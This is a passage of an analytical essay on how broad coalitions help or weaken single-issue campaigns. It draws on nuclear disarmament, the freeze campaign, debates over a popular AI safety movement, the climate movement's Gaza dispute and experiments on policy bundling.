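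Lee and colleagues credit doctors with a part in the 1963 ban on above-ground nuclear tests and the 1987 treaty that eliminated the superpowers' intermediate-range missiles. The test ban followed PSR's campaigning and a survey in St Louis that found radioactive strontium-90 in children's teeth. The claim about the test ban is easier to believe, because fallout was already reaching children's bodies and a ban would quickly reduce it, which gave parents an immediate reason to care. For the 1987 treaty, Lee and colleagues cite an article by Lown and Chazov themselves, who knew what they had said to Soviet leaders but were poorly placed to judge how much it mattered compared with the other changes in Moscow.

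IPPNW later started the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won its own Nobel Peace Prize in 2017 after 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state supports the treaty.

In May 2025, the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), again debated whether nuclear war is a medical issue. The WHO had reported on nuclear war and health in 1983, 1987 and 1993. According to IPPNW's *We need to end nuclear weapons before they end us* (2025), the WHO's mandate to work on the subject lapsed in 2020 as a matter of routine. IPPNW proposed a new mandate, and twelve countries sponsored a resolution. The resolution, the World Health Assembly's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025), asks the WHO to update the old reports and to report on its progress in 2029.

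Britain, speaking for about 16 European countries, argued that the world already knew nuclear war would be devastating, and that the study would duplicate work by a new United Nations panel when the WHO was short of money. India doubted that the WHO was the right forum. Fletcher (2025), in *WHO Mandated to Update of 30-Year-Old Review on Health Impacts*, reports that the resolution passed by 84 votes to 14, with 28 abstentions. IPPNW's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025) gives 86 votes in favour. Russia, North Korea, Britain and France were among the countries that voted against.

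Many supporters spoke about harm that nuclear weapons had already done. Samoa's delegate described people in the Pacific still suffering from the tests of the 1950s and 1960s, and Algeria's described cancer and birth defects near the French test sites in the Sahara. In a joint statement, the People's Health Movement and Public Services International, a federation of public sector unions, instead warned that a nuclear conflict could be "species-ending" and urged governments to support the resolution (PHM and PSI, 2025). The two kinds of argument were easy to combine because supporters were asking a health agency to study health. The decision did not commit any government to giving up warheads.

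### How the freeze held a broad coalition

Unions had more at stake than doctors, because some of their members built the weapons. In the United States, unions took up the issue mainly through the nuclear freeze campaign. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. She considered the two arsenals roughly equal, so neither side would fall behind by stopping. A halt would also prevent a new generation of accurate missiles that might tempt one side to strike first.

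Supporters of the proposal had to agree on very little. Because it bound both governments, they did not have to trust Moscow or accept unilateral disarmament. It left existing weapons in place, so even people who believed in deterrence could support it. Supporters also did not have to agree on what was driving the arms race, a question that had badly divided peace groups. A Catholic bishop and a socialist shop steward could both vote for it, and its simplest version was short enough to print on a ballot paper.

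| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Vote in 62 towns in western Massachusetts | Majority in 59 |
| June 1982 | Rally in New York | Nearly one million people |
| August 1982 | Freeze resolution in the House of Representatives | Lost, 202 to 204 |
| Autumn 1982 | Ballots in ten states | Passed in nine, with about 60% of all votes |
| May 1983 | Amended freeze resolution in the House | Passed, 278 to 149 |
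| October 1983 | Freeze measure in the Senate | Blocked, 58 to 40 |

In western Massachusetts, voters backed a nuclear freeze in 30 of the 33 towns that chose Ronald Reagan for president on the same day. This was strong evidence that the freeze had broad support, but also an early sign that people could support it and still vote for a candidate who opposed it.

Demands at the New York rally on 12 June 1982 went beyond a nuclear freeze. Intondi describes a large contingent of minority groups, organised under the Reverend Herbert Daughtry's National Black United Front, that marched through Harlem. They demanded an end to the arms race and a shift of money from defence to the poor. They linked disarmament to poverty much as King had done, while President Reagan was raising military spending and cutting social programmes. They could make that link at a joint rally without adding social spending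 to the freeze proposal that voters would see in the autumn.

### Jobs in weapons plants

Several large unions endorsed the freeze, including the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, the United Auto Workers and the International Association of Machinists. The decision was fairly easy for the public employees, because few of them worked on weapons and many depended on budgets that competed with the Pentagon's.

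The other two unions had members whose work a freeze might end. Auto Workers members built the B-1 bomber for Rockwell in California, and Machinists made submarine-launched missiles for Lockheed. William Winpisinger, the Machinists' president, argued that military spending harmed his members as a whole because the same money would create more jobs in civilian industry, and a study commissioned by his union supported him. Like Klein's comparison of pipelines with public transport, his argument was about the total number of jobs, so it didn't guarantee work for a machinist at a particular missile plant.

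The AFL-CIO took a different position from Winpisinger's. Its president, Lane Kirkland, was a leader of the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for a stronger military to oppose the Soviet Union. A union endorsement of the freeze therefore did not mean that organised labour had agreed on foreign policy, or that members in weapons plants had agreed to anything. Endorsement also required little of most unions, which could pass a resolution and send a contingent to a rally without calling a strike or asking anybody to refuse work.

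Tony Mazzocchi had a better answer for workers whose jobs were at risk. His union, the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers, represented people at plants that enriched uranium for the government, so disarmament and environmental rules both threatened some of its members. He drew on the GI Bill, the 1944 law that gave returning soldiers money for education and living costs, which he had used himself after the Second World War. He reasoned that if the country could support millions of people whose work as soldiers had ended, it could do the same for workers whose products had become too dangerous to make.

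By the early 1990s he was calling this a Superfund for workers, after the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste. "There is a Superfund for dirt," he said. "There ought to be one for workers." Displaced workers would receive full wages and benefits for up to four years while they studied, and the fund would pay their tuition. They would not have to prove that a particular job was waiting for them. The idea developed into what unions now call a "just transition".

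The cost need not be prohibitive. If a disarmament agreement displaced 50,000 weapons workers, and wages, benefits and tuition came to $100,000 a year for each, four years of support would cost $20 billion, or $5 billion a year. Lee and colleagues estimate that the world spent $91.4 billion on nuclear weapons in 2023, and that the United States accounted for 56% of this, or about $51 billion. The fund would take about a tenth of that US amount each year for four years.

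The harder problem was that workers would lose their jobs when the agreement took effect, but would have to trust later Congresses to keep paying. Older workers might also not want to become students, and a town that lost its only large plant would still lose the plant's tax revenue. Congress never created the fund. It also never passed the bills introduced by Representative Ted Weiss of New York, which would have required committees of managers and workers at plants dependent on military contracts to plan civilian production in advance.

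Workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British company that did much of its business with the military, tried to make such a plan. In 1976 their shop stewards proposed about 150 alternative products, including heat pumps and improved kidney machines. Their plan would have kept skilled teams together, which Mazzocchi's fund would not. But management rejected it, and the workers had no power to decide what the company made. Mazzocchi's fund needed a government's consent instead of an employer's. Unions in the freeze coalition had some influence over legislators, but they did not make the fund a condition of their support. If they had, weapons workers would have had a stronger reason to back the freeze, though voters who cared only about missiles might have been less willing to pay for the fund.

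### Why the freeze declined

The House resolution of May 1983 was the campaign's greatest success in Congress, but amendments had left room for exceptions, and it could not compel the president to do anything. Three weeks later the House released money for testing the MX, a new missile that a real freeze would have stopped. Some members voted for both, because the demand was broad enough to attract them and gave them an easy way to satisfy their constituents.

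Reagan also appealed to voters who feared nuclear war. In April 1982 he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and he told those protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. In March 1983 he proposed a missile defence, which offered voters protection without an agreement with Moscow. The Democrats endorsed the freeze in 1984, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, lost 49 states. Many freeze supporters evidently cared more about the economy, or trusted Reagan to negotiate from strength.

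The political scientist David Meyer has argued that the nuclear freeze campaign lost force as politicians adopted its language and softened its demand. Activists put their effort into Congress and then into an election, and had little to offer local groups when both failed. Press coverage declined, and in 1987 the national freeze organisation merged with SANE, an older disarmament group.

Union jobs explain little of this decline. Weapons workers could press their own representatives, but no large union led a revolt against the freeze, and enough senators supported Reagan's policy on its merits to block it. The coalition's breadth didn't cause the decline by adding too many demands either, because the freeze campaign kept to one. Many people agreed with the freeze, but too few based their vote on it.

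The campaign still influenced policy. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser from 1983, later told the historian Lawrence Wittner that the administration had seen the freeze as a serious threat to congressional support for its new weapons. Wittner thinks this pressure moved Reagan towards negotiation. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, probably mattered more, because he made concessions that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Under the treaty he and Reagan signed in 1987, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, whereas the freeze would have left all existing missiles in place.

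## How a broad agenda can weaken a cause

The nuclear freeze campaign kept to one demand, so we can learn little from its decline about what happens when a group adds more. Campaigners who fear a broad agenda usually call the danger "dilution", but they use the word for several different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. An understaffed group can hire more people, for example, but hiring won't bring back members who resigned in protest.

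### Five failures that people call dilution

The simplest way a broad agenda can weaken a cause is by dividing effort. Staff who work on a second cause have less time for the first, and the damage can be out of proportion to the hours lost. If it takes eight organisers to get a bill out of committee, a group that moves three of its ten to another campaign may lose the bill. A sign of this problem is that the hours and money spent on the main demand fall while the total budget stays level.

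A group can also lose members who reject the added cause. Suppose a group of 10,000 takes up a cause that 60% of its members favour and 15% oppose. If one in five opponents resigns, the group loses 300 people. Only new members can make up for this loss, because the 6,000 who approve already belong, so a comfortable majority in a members' poll is a poor guide to whether the group will grow. Resignation letters that name the new cause are the obvious sign of such losses, but many people leave by simply not renewing.

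A movement is captured when the aim of a stronger or more popular partner replaces its original aim. This can happen while the movement's budget and membership are growing. The partner supplies most of the money or the turnout, and leaders learn to avoid anything that would upset it. The movement's publicity is weak evidence of capture, since campaigners often choose whatever message works best. A better sign is how leaders respond to an offer that grants the original demand and nothing else. If they refuse because the offer does nothing for their partner, they may have been captured, unless they have good reason to think they will need that partner again.

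A broad agenda can polarise opinion outside the campaign along party lines. Most voters and legislators know little about AI policy or missile types, so they judge a campaign partly by the other causes its supporters back. A conservative who hears the same people demand AI inspections and looser immigration rules may oppose the inspections without finding out what they involve. This polarisation shows up as a growing gap between the parties' supporters over a demand that has not changed.

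Partners may also agree only in words, and their unity may last only until someone has to write a definition. The AI researcher Andrew Critch called this a "conflationary alliance" in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). *Conflationary Alliances*, the introduction to Critch's series on the subject, gives the example of people who have different notions of justice but team up because they all think something called justice is very good. They face a constant tension, because if they work out what each of them means, they may find that they disagree, and if they don't, they can't settle what to do. Critch tries not to build such alliances without being willing to say openly that members may mean different things.

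The bill to pause data centres that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 is a good example. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Sanders spoke at length about human extinction when he announced it. Ocasio-Cortez also used the word "existential", but to describe deepfakes, electricity costs and immigration enforcement. The bill would keep the pause in place until Congress had made sure that AI was "safe and effective", but it defined neither word.

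A broad alliance can still block a proposal. In 2025 a mixed group, from Nashville musicians to people who feared extinction, helped defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht points out in *Seductive Salience* that they only had to agree on opposing the moratorium. When Congress turned to what it should do about AI, they had little agreement on what to ask for.

### Leicht's case against a popular AI safety movement

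Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, had already warned AI safety groups about several of these failures. In September 2025 Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, urged donors to stay away from efforts to create a mass movement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Few people will join a movement because of technical arguments about loss of control, so organisers will have to recruit through fears about jobs, the environment and big technology companies.
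2. Members commit themselves to specific demands, but the demands that would make AI safer keep changing.
3. Members cannot see whether the danger is falling, so they have no shared measure by which to judge a change of demand.
4. The popular issues that brought people in will therefore take over.
5. Opponents will trace the movement to its donors and use this to discredit public support that is real.

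The second step depends on how AI develops. Suppose a movement wins a law covering every system trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If developers then find they can get the same ability by training a system less and letting it compute for longer over each answer, the law won't cover the systems it was meant to. A few experts can change their recommendation in a week, but thousands of people who marched for the old limit may see the change as a betrayal. Leicht cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with many different motives behind a single policy but failed to move them on to another one afterwards.

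The Brexit example is weaker than it looked, because many of the same voters later supported the same leader, Nigel Farage, who told them that elites had thwarted Brexit. A movement can evidently survive a change of demand if it keeps the same opponent. That would not reassure Leicht much, because he objects that such movements produce bad policy. He also wrote that AI safety had no goal as ambitious as leaving the EU, but the 2026 bill to ban superintelligence provides one. A ban would go out of date more slowly than a limit on computing power, though legislators would still have to define what they were banning. Leicht thinks a popular movement for a pause is doomed to fail, but people who think a pause is the right policy have much less reason than he does to worry that useful demands keep changing.

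He has a stronger case on the third step. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everybody could count the deaths, and disarmament campaigners could count missiles. Nobody can observe the chance of extinction from AI, and some apparent victories may increase the danger. For example, campaigners might celebrate if public pressure stopped a company from releasing its most advanced system, but the company could still be using it internally with less outside scrutiny. An AI movement could count inspections or laws instead, but members would have to trust that these made anyone safer.

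#### Whether popular issues would take over

Leicht predicts that the movement would become an "everything bagel of populist commitments", because worries about bias, inequality or corporate power are easier to act on than loss of control. Alex McCoy, a progressive organiser, and John Sherman, who runs an organisation that warns the public about extinction from AI, disagreed in *The AI safety movement needs normies* (Transformer, spring 2026). McCoy argued that Congress would legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that took part would shape the result. He did not believe that people warning about extinction could match the industry's money and influence unless they allied with larger constituencies.

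Sherman's main concern is extinction, but he thinks people will come to share it by "side roads", such as a parent's worry about a chatbot or a data centre behind the local school. He told critics of this approach that they were stuck. His argument depends on people moving from these worries to a concern about extinction, and there is little sign so far that many opponents of data centres have done so.

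In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. McCoy concludes from this that AI safety needs partners, while Leicht concludes that the partners would be strong enough to do as they liked. He has observed that environmental and labour groups have larger lobbies and constituencies, so they will get their way whenever there is a trade-off. Both can be right, because an alliance is fairly safe for the weaker side when the partners' demands are compatible, but risky when one side can win by giving up what the other wants.

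Such a choice arose in June 2026 over a draft law by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes a 269-page draft that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, according to Leicht's *The Flood*, Congress would have passed a more enforceable federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI and strengthened the federal centre that tests AI systems. People who cared only about catastrophic risk would have faced a difficult decision, gaining federal rules but losing state ones.

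Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft outright. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) reports that the Service Employees International Union and more than 130 other organisations did too. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Leicht calls the leading AI safety advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan. The advertisements highlighted risks to children and civil rights, according to the group's announcement (MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*). Leicht complained that they did not discuss the draft's effect on AI safety. He thought the group had tied itself to an "almost impossibly broad" alliance, whose unions and child-safety groups would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk.

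This looks like capture, but the group could have had other reasons to object. ArcaMax reports that Brad Carson, the group's president, argued that the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a national maximum and prevent states from dealing with new harms as the technology changed. Somebody who feared only extinction could agree with him, particularly if they expected the dangers to change faster than Congress could act. The group may also have expected a better offer later. Another safety organisation, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft for being bipartisan, so AI safety groups did not all take the same position. Leicht, who liked the draft, admits that it would probably never have passed anyway. An offer with much stronger safety rules and the same limits on states would have been a clearer test, but nobody made one.

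#### Manufactured support and Humans First

The last step in Leicht's argument concerns "astroturfing", which means manufacturing support that is supposed to look spontaneous. He argues that 99 senators voted to drop the proposed moratorium in 2025 partly because they believed ordinary conservatives opposed it. A legislator cares about 5,000 activists mainly as a sign of what many more voters think. If donors turn out to have recruited and placed those activists, the legislator learns much less from them and may start to distrust genuine callers too.

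Humans First tried to bring the left and the right together in one group. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, developed the group and lent it money. It launched publicly in March 2026 with a left-wing branch under McCoy and a right-wing one under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A month later it became a purely conservative organisation led by Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner that the joint group "just wasn't going to work" because the left and the right used different language and operated in completely different ways (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026).

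Critics close to the White House had been calling Humans First a front for wealthy donors. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* suggests that the accusation played a significant part in the split, and reports that it continued after the change to a conservative group. By August, Humans First had still not repaid the loan, and McCoy had left the separate left-wing group he had been helping to set up. Transformer has a stake in the story because its main funder has also given money to the Center for AI Safety, though its account is hardly flattering to either.

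Leicht was therefore right that opponents would trace the funding, but it is less clear that they discredited real support. Transformer found the criticism mostly on the social network X and in private conversations in Washington, and in November voters approved nearly every data centre restriction on the ballot. Most of those campaigns had started locally, without AI safety donors, which fits Leicht's view that support is worth more when it isn't manufactured.

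He also feared that the public would blame careful experts for the behaviour of radicals. The Center for AI Safety had earlier hired Sherman to direct its public engagement, but dropped him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over a petrol bomb attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat group of PauseAI, which condemned the attack. But he had written about extinction, so a narrower agenda would not have spared PauseAI the association, and any movement open to the public takes the same risk, however many causes it has.

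For these reasons Leicht would prefer several narrow organisations, each speaking for one group such as artists or young people.

### Whether AI safety can afford a second cause

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, is about advocates who take up other subjects without expecting to gain supporters, unlike organisers who recruit through popular issues. It gives the example of an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute, but also posts constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people will wonder how real the asteroid can be if she has attention to spare, and they will start to think of the asteroid as one more political cause.

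AI safety groups cannot stay out of politics, because they want to regulate some of the richest companies in the world, and the post does not ask them to. It distinguishes two kinds of political activity. "Load-bearing" politics is whatever the mission requires, such as licences for AI developers, limits on computing power and international treaties. "Hobby" politics is everything else, including opinions on the Middle East, immigration, feminism or housing. An advocate who posts about housing risks the credibility of the whole movement, because people who dislike the opinion may stop listening to other advocates too.

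Safety organisations should take positions only on AI. The more public a person's role in the movement, the less they should say about their other causes. The movement should also make a deliberate effort to build support on both the left and the right.

One commenter tested the asteroid argument against the example of Richard Stallman, the free software campaigner, who posts about climate change almost every day and about many other subjects. The commenter did not doubt that Stallman took climate change seriously, and thought that anyone who spends decades trying to save the world should also help make it worth living in. The author replied that Stallman had repeatedly driven away potential supporters of his main cause. Looking insincere and driving away supporters are separate problems. Stallman's readers can see that he still works on climate change, so his other interests do not make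 him look insincere, but each of them can still annoy some readers.

#### Deciding what the mission requires

The distinction is much easier to apply to housing policy than to corporate power. Another commenter, in *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, expected AI to kill everyone, most likely by first giving a few people enough power to rule as dictators. On that view, a campaign against concentrated power is part of preventing the catastrophe. Other readers noted that many people in AI safety trace all these problems to one root cause, such as people's failure to coordinate. Anyone who believes this can call almost any issue essential to the cause, so the rule will only restrain people who already agree about how the catastrophe would happen.

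A demand can also be necessary for political reasons. A fund to retrain workers, like the one Tony Mazzocchi proposed for weapons plants, would not help control an AI system, but it would be necessary if an AI law needed union votes to pass and unions would support the law only with the fund included. The post's limit, the politics needed to achieve AI safety's central aims, would seem to allow such a demand. It would still exclude a general statement on labour policy that won no votes.

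#### The climate analogy

Much of the post's argument rests on climate change, which its author says became a left-wing cause even though campaigners had the most universal appeal imaginable, saving the planet for everybody's children. The industries that would lose money spent decades presenting the issue as a left-wing obsession. The left also already liked the proposed remedies, such as regulation and international agreements. Activists then spoke out on one unrelated cause after another, which confirmed the suspicion sceptical Republicans had been told to hold, that the climate was part of a package of causes.

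A commenter called this too simple to be useful and pointed out that nearly half of the people who would consider voting for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour action on climate change. British climate groups have taken up other causes too, so the example counts against the idea that activists' lack of discipline was the main cause of the damage in the United States. The post also gives two other explanations, the industry's campaign and the nature of the remedies, and discipline would have removed neither. The nuclear freeze campaign kept to one demand, but the Democrats still adopted it while a Republican president opposed it. Staying silent on other issues may give opponents less to use against a campaign, but AI companies that expect to lose money from regulation will look for other material.

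One critic rejected the aim of pleasing both parties. The critic argued that AI safety advocates had avoided the left, and that many of them therefore saw nothing wrong with joining AI companies and ended up helping the race they feared. The author replied that Republicans would hold power for several more years and that much of the left did not believe AI would be transformative, but acknowledged that Sanders was an obvious exception.

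### The climate movement and Gaza

The climate movement argued publicly over a second cause after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its war in Gaza. Later that month Greta Thunberg, who had started the school strikes that became Fridays for Future, posted a photograph of herself with a sign reading "stand with Gaza". The movement's international Instagram account then accused Israel of "75 years of oppression and ethnic cleansing". According to The Irish Times' *Pressure builds on German Fridays for Future over Thunberg Gaza claims* (2023), the German branch had no warning of the post. Its best-known member, Luisa Neubauer, insisted that the international organisation did not speak for the national ones.

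That did not satisfy German politicians and commentators across the political spectrum, who demanded that the branch break with Thunberg. The branch affirmed Israel's right to exist, expressed solidarity with the victims of Hamas, and said it also saw the suffering of people in Gaza. On 12 November, Thunberg shared a stage in Amsterdam with Palestinian and Afghan women. A man took the microphone from her and said he had come for a climate protest, not a political view. She also led a chant of "no climate justice on occupied land". Two days later, the German branch said she did not represent its views on the conflict (Mishra, 2023, *German branch of ‘Fridays for Future’ distances itself from Greta Thunberg*).

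Other organisations chose different positions, which Mother Jones' *The War in Gaza Has Come for the Climate Movement* describes:

| Organisation | What it did |
|---|---|
| Fridays for Future Sweden, with Thunberg | Defended speaking out for Palestinians as part of climate justice |
| Fridays for Future Germany | Affirmed Israel's right to exist, expressed concern for both peoples and distanced itself from the international posts |
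| 350.org | Called for a ceasefire and respect for humanitarian law, and stressed peace on both sides |
| Greenpeace | Made similar demands and condemned attacks on civilians by anyone |
| Friends of the Earth UK | Declared solidarity with its Palestinian sister organisation |
| Some other groups | Made no comment |

In December, Thunberg and the Swedish branch of Fridays for Future rejected the charge that politics was new to the movement. They wrote in *We won't stop speaking out about Gaza's suffering* that the movement had been political from the start because it pursued justice. They argued that people campaign for climate justice because they care about human beings and their rights, so they should also speak up when a war kills people or drives them from their homes.

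Opponents thought the war would split the climate movement and reduce its public support. Stefan Aykut, a sociologist at the University of Hamburg, told the Guardian (in a report republished by Mother Jones) that building a movement was "not a simple maths problem" of adding groups until they form a majority, because each new group may alienate somebody else. He also said that a climate movement has most effect in the countries with the greatest power over emissions. That makes German opinion matter more than it would in a purely moral argument. If German voters turned against climate campaigners, people in poorer countries would suffer from the extra warming.

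The disagreement was about more than tactics. De Moor (2024) explains in *Should a Climate Activist Stand up for Gaza?* that activists who see climate change as a separate problem can sensibly work on it alone. Those who see it as a symptom of an unjust system think that treating one symptom will fail and that, even if it worked, ignoring the others would be wrong. De Moor adds that environmentalists have had links with the peace movement since the 1970s, and concludes that internal conflict over such issues can be productive. That is true, but the article does not show that this conflict was productive.

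"Climate justice" had been a conflationary term. One activist could use it to mean cutting emissions without hurting the poor, another could use it to mean ending every form of oppression, and both could campaign under the same slogan. The war forced them to say which they meant, and the German branch's relations with Thunberg suffered as a result. In Table.Media's *Neubauer* (2023), Neubauer was asked whether she could imagine Thunberg at the next German climate strike. She said that the question did not currently arise and warned that activists risked dividing themselves.

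A group that refused to comment could also have lost the trust of other campaigners. In the same interview, Neubauer spoke of distrust towards "white, European climate activists" in the international movement. A large network of small farmers and a Palestinian environmental coalition boycotted that year's UN climate summit, and other campaigners used the summit to call for a ceasefire. 350.org's position offered something to both sides, though nobody appears to have measured whether it kept more supporters than the alternatives would have.

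#### What the dispute did to support

No good measurement of the dispute's effect on membership or donations has come to light. The closest thing to a measured effect on public support is an online survey of Israelis in December 2023, which an Israeli environmental association commissioned. Hayadan's *The damage Greta Thunberg caused to the Israeli climate efforts* reports the results:

| Reported effect of international activists' statements on the importance people gave to fighting climate change | Share |
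|---|---|
| Very negative | 8% |
| Somewhat negative | 19% |
| None | 64% |
| Somewhat positive | 6% |
| Very positive | 2% |

A further finding supports Leicht's fear of guilt by association. About 45% said the statements had worsened their opinion of international environmental organisations, and 26% said the same of Israeli ones, even though they had not made the statements. Still, 68% said the fight against climate change was important to them personally.

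The survey asked people to judge how their own opinions had changed, which people do badly, and angry respondents may have exaggerated. Israelis in the third month of a war were also among the people least likely to forgive the statements. We can learn almost nothing from the figures about Germany, where Fridays for Future had far more influence on emissions, or about people elsewhere whom the statements may have attracted.

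DW reports that Fridays for Future has lost the momentum it had when it regularly brought tens of thousands of young people onto German streets. The size of the protests can't show how much of this decline the war caused, because the movement already had other problems. A sociologist quoted in *Zukunft von Fridays for Future* (2025) says that Thunberg's role as a leader had been shrinking since 2019 or 2020. Disputes about Israel also predated the war. A local branch in Bremen had dissolved by early 2023, mainly because of its hostility to Israel, according to Jungle World (2023), a left-wing weekly that was very critical of the branch. The pandemic had also stopped large protests.

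The case is therefore good evidence that a second cause can split an organisation and use up its leaders' time, but weak evidence of how many supporters it loses as a result. It also shows that a loose network with a shared name is especially vulnerable to these problems, since the Germans had to answer for a post they had neither written nor approved.

### When a union or civil rights group takes on a catastrophic risk

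These failures can happen whichever cause a group took up first. A voting rights group does much of its legal work in the months before an election. If its only technology lawyer spends those months on a bill about superintelligence, the group cannot make up for any filing deadline it misses. An AI safety group that lends a lawyer to a voting rights case may find it easier to catch up, though people who expect a catastrophe soon would dispute that.

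Union members can sometimes leave while losing unusually little. In the United States, public employees can stop paying their union and still benefit from the contract it negotiates. A nurse at a public hospital who left because she thought talk of human extinction was nonsense would lose her vote in union elections but keep her pay rise. The union would have less money for the next negotiation, since the nurses who welcomed the new cause would not pay higher dues to make up for hers.

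A small protest in New Jersey in July 2026 shows how a partner can cause this kind of trouble even when the joint demand is narrow. Renee Spaziani and her neighbours in Union County, who were fighting a local data centre, joined a national day of protest called by Humans First. Transformer reports that some progressives considering attending wrote to her in alarm. They feared that Humans First also supported immigration raids, war and attacks on women's rights, though they did not object to the demand itself. Spaziani learned of Kremer's part in the January 2021 rally only when a journalist told her on the day of the protest. More than 30 people came despite smoke and heavy rain, and nobody knows how many stayed away.

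Funding is the most likely way for outside interests to capture a campaign. Some child-safety groups left a coalition on AI in 2026 when they found out that OpenAI was funding it, according to Transformer. Donors who fear extinction could have a similar effect, though with better motives. Leicht expected many employees of AI companies to become very rich when those companies went public, and some of them to spend the money on AI policy. If a patients' charity with an income of $2 million accepted another $1 million a year to work on AI, a third of its income would come from people with one overriding concern. Congress might then offer strict rules on superintelligence in exchange for cancelling state laws on medical software, and the donors might want that deal even if patients needed the state laws. The charity's leaders would have to choose between the two groups, and only the donors could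 force them to lay off staff the following month by withdrawing funding.

A union that takes up a polarising issue could lose votes for its original demand. A nurses' union, for example, may need several Republican votes to pass a state staffing law. If it also campaigns for the superintelligence ban that Sanders proposed, those Republicans may see the staffing bill as part of Sanders's programme. The NAACP's board had a similar worry about Vietnam in 1967. The danger would be smaller if conservatives were campaigning for the same AI law, as some have been, and larger if the union issued a joint statement with a partisan group.

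A warehouse union and an AI researcher could both sign a call for "safe AI" while meaning different things by "safe". To the union it means guards on machines and a humane pace of work, and to the researcher it may mean that nobody loses control of a superintelligent system. Their alliance could hold until a company slowed its warehouse software but carried on building superintelligence, at which point the union would consider the campaign won. The union and the researcher could discover this difference before signing by agreeing on what the company would have to do to meet the demand.

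## What experiments show about combining issues

Partners who agree on the wording of a joint demand still have to guess whether the public will prefer it to two separate demands. Researchers have tested this most directly on climate policy. Two American teams tested bundled programmes, a tactic known as policy bundling, and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

The Green New Deal prompted much of this work. Earlier attempts to pass federal climate legislation had relied on a coalition of leaders from both parties. The Green New Deal's backers wanted mass support instead, and hoped that measures on healthcare, housing and wages would attract people who did not think of themselves as environmentalists. But the same measures risked driving away conservatives and centrists.

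### Choosing between two packages

Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed 2,476 Americans in June and July 2019 for *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (2020). In the main experiment, each participant saw three pairs of randomly assembled policy packages and chose one package from each pair. Each package could include a social programme, an economic programme and a carbon tax, and each stated how much it would add to household energy bills, what it would cost the government and which party's politicians sponsored it.

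Because the packages were assembled at random, the researchers could isolate the effect of a single item. For example, they compared how often people chose packages that included affordable housing with how often they chose packages that had no social programme. The two sets of packages were otherwise the same on average. Researchers call the difference between the two percentages the "average marginal component effect".

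| Addition | Effect on how often people chose the package | Effect among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 points | No clear change |
| Affordable housing | +11 points | No clear change |
| Unionised clean-energy jobs | +10 points | No clear change |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 points | No clear change |
| Free college tuition | +8 points | Fell |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 points | Fell |
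| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 points | No clear change |

The published effects imply that participants chose packages with affordable housing about 54% of the time and packages with no social programme about 43% of the time. This 11-point difference does not mean that support for climate policy rose by 11 points. Participants had to choose one package from each pair, even if they disliked both, so packages were chosen half the time on average, however popular they were.

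A campaign that adds a popular programme could lose the support it gains if it pays for the programme through energy bills. People were 12 points less likely to choose a package that added $35 a month to household energy bills than one that added $10, a loss as large as the gain from a job guarantee. At $55 the loss was 21 points, the largest effect in the experiment.

Most of these results concern a climate campaign that takes up immediate causes. There is weak evidence about the reverse, a campaign on an immediate cause that takes up climate, because some packages included a carbon tax and others did not. Including the tax made people 4 to 6 points more likely to choose a package, and Bergquist and colleagues found no significant loss of support among Republicans. A housing campaign that added a carbon tax might therefore gain a little support, as long as the tax did not raise energy bills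 much.

In a second experiment with the same participants, a plan to close coal plants by 2030 divided the parties, as social programmes had. It gained about 9 points among Democrats and lost about 9 among Republicans. Participants also preferred bills with sponsors from both parties to bills sponsored only by Democrats, a preference that came entirely from Republicans. A campaign that wants to recruit across party lines may therefore need to consider who makes the request as well as what is in the bill.

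For civil rights groups, the results by race may matter more than the average result. Health insurance and free college increased support much more clearly among Black and Hispanic Americans than among white Americans. The Rockefeller Family Fund and a research institute at the University of California, Santa Barbara funded the survey.

### Rating one proposal at a time

Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, divided 2,521 American adults at random into five groups in August and September 2021. Everyone rated the same four climate policies: a carbon tax with the revenue returned to taxpayers, research funding, tax incentives for renewable energy, and a requirement for 80% carbon-free electricity by 2030. One group saw these policies alone. Each of the others saw every policy paired with one addition:

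- **Infrastructure.** Better roads, bridges and railways.
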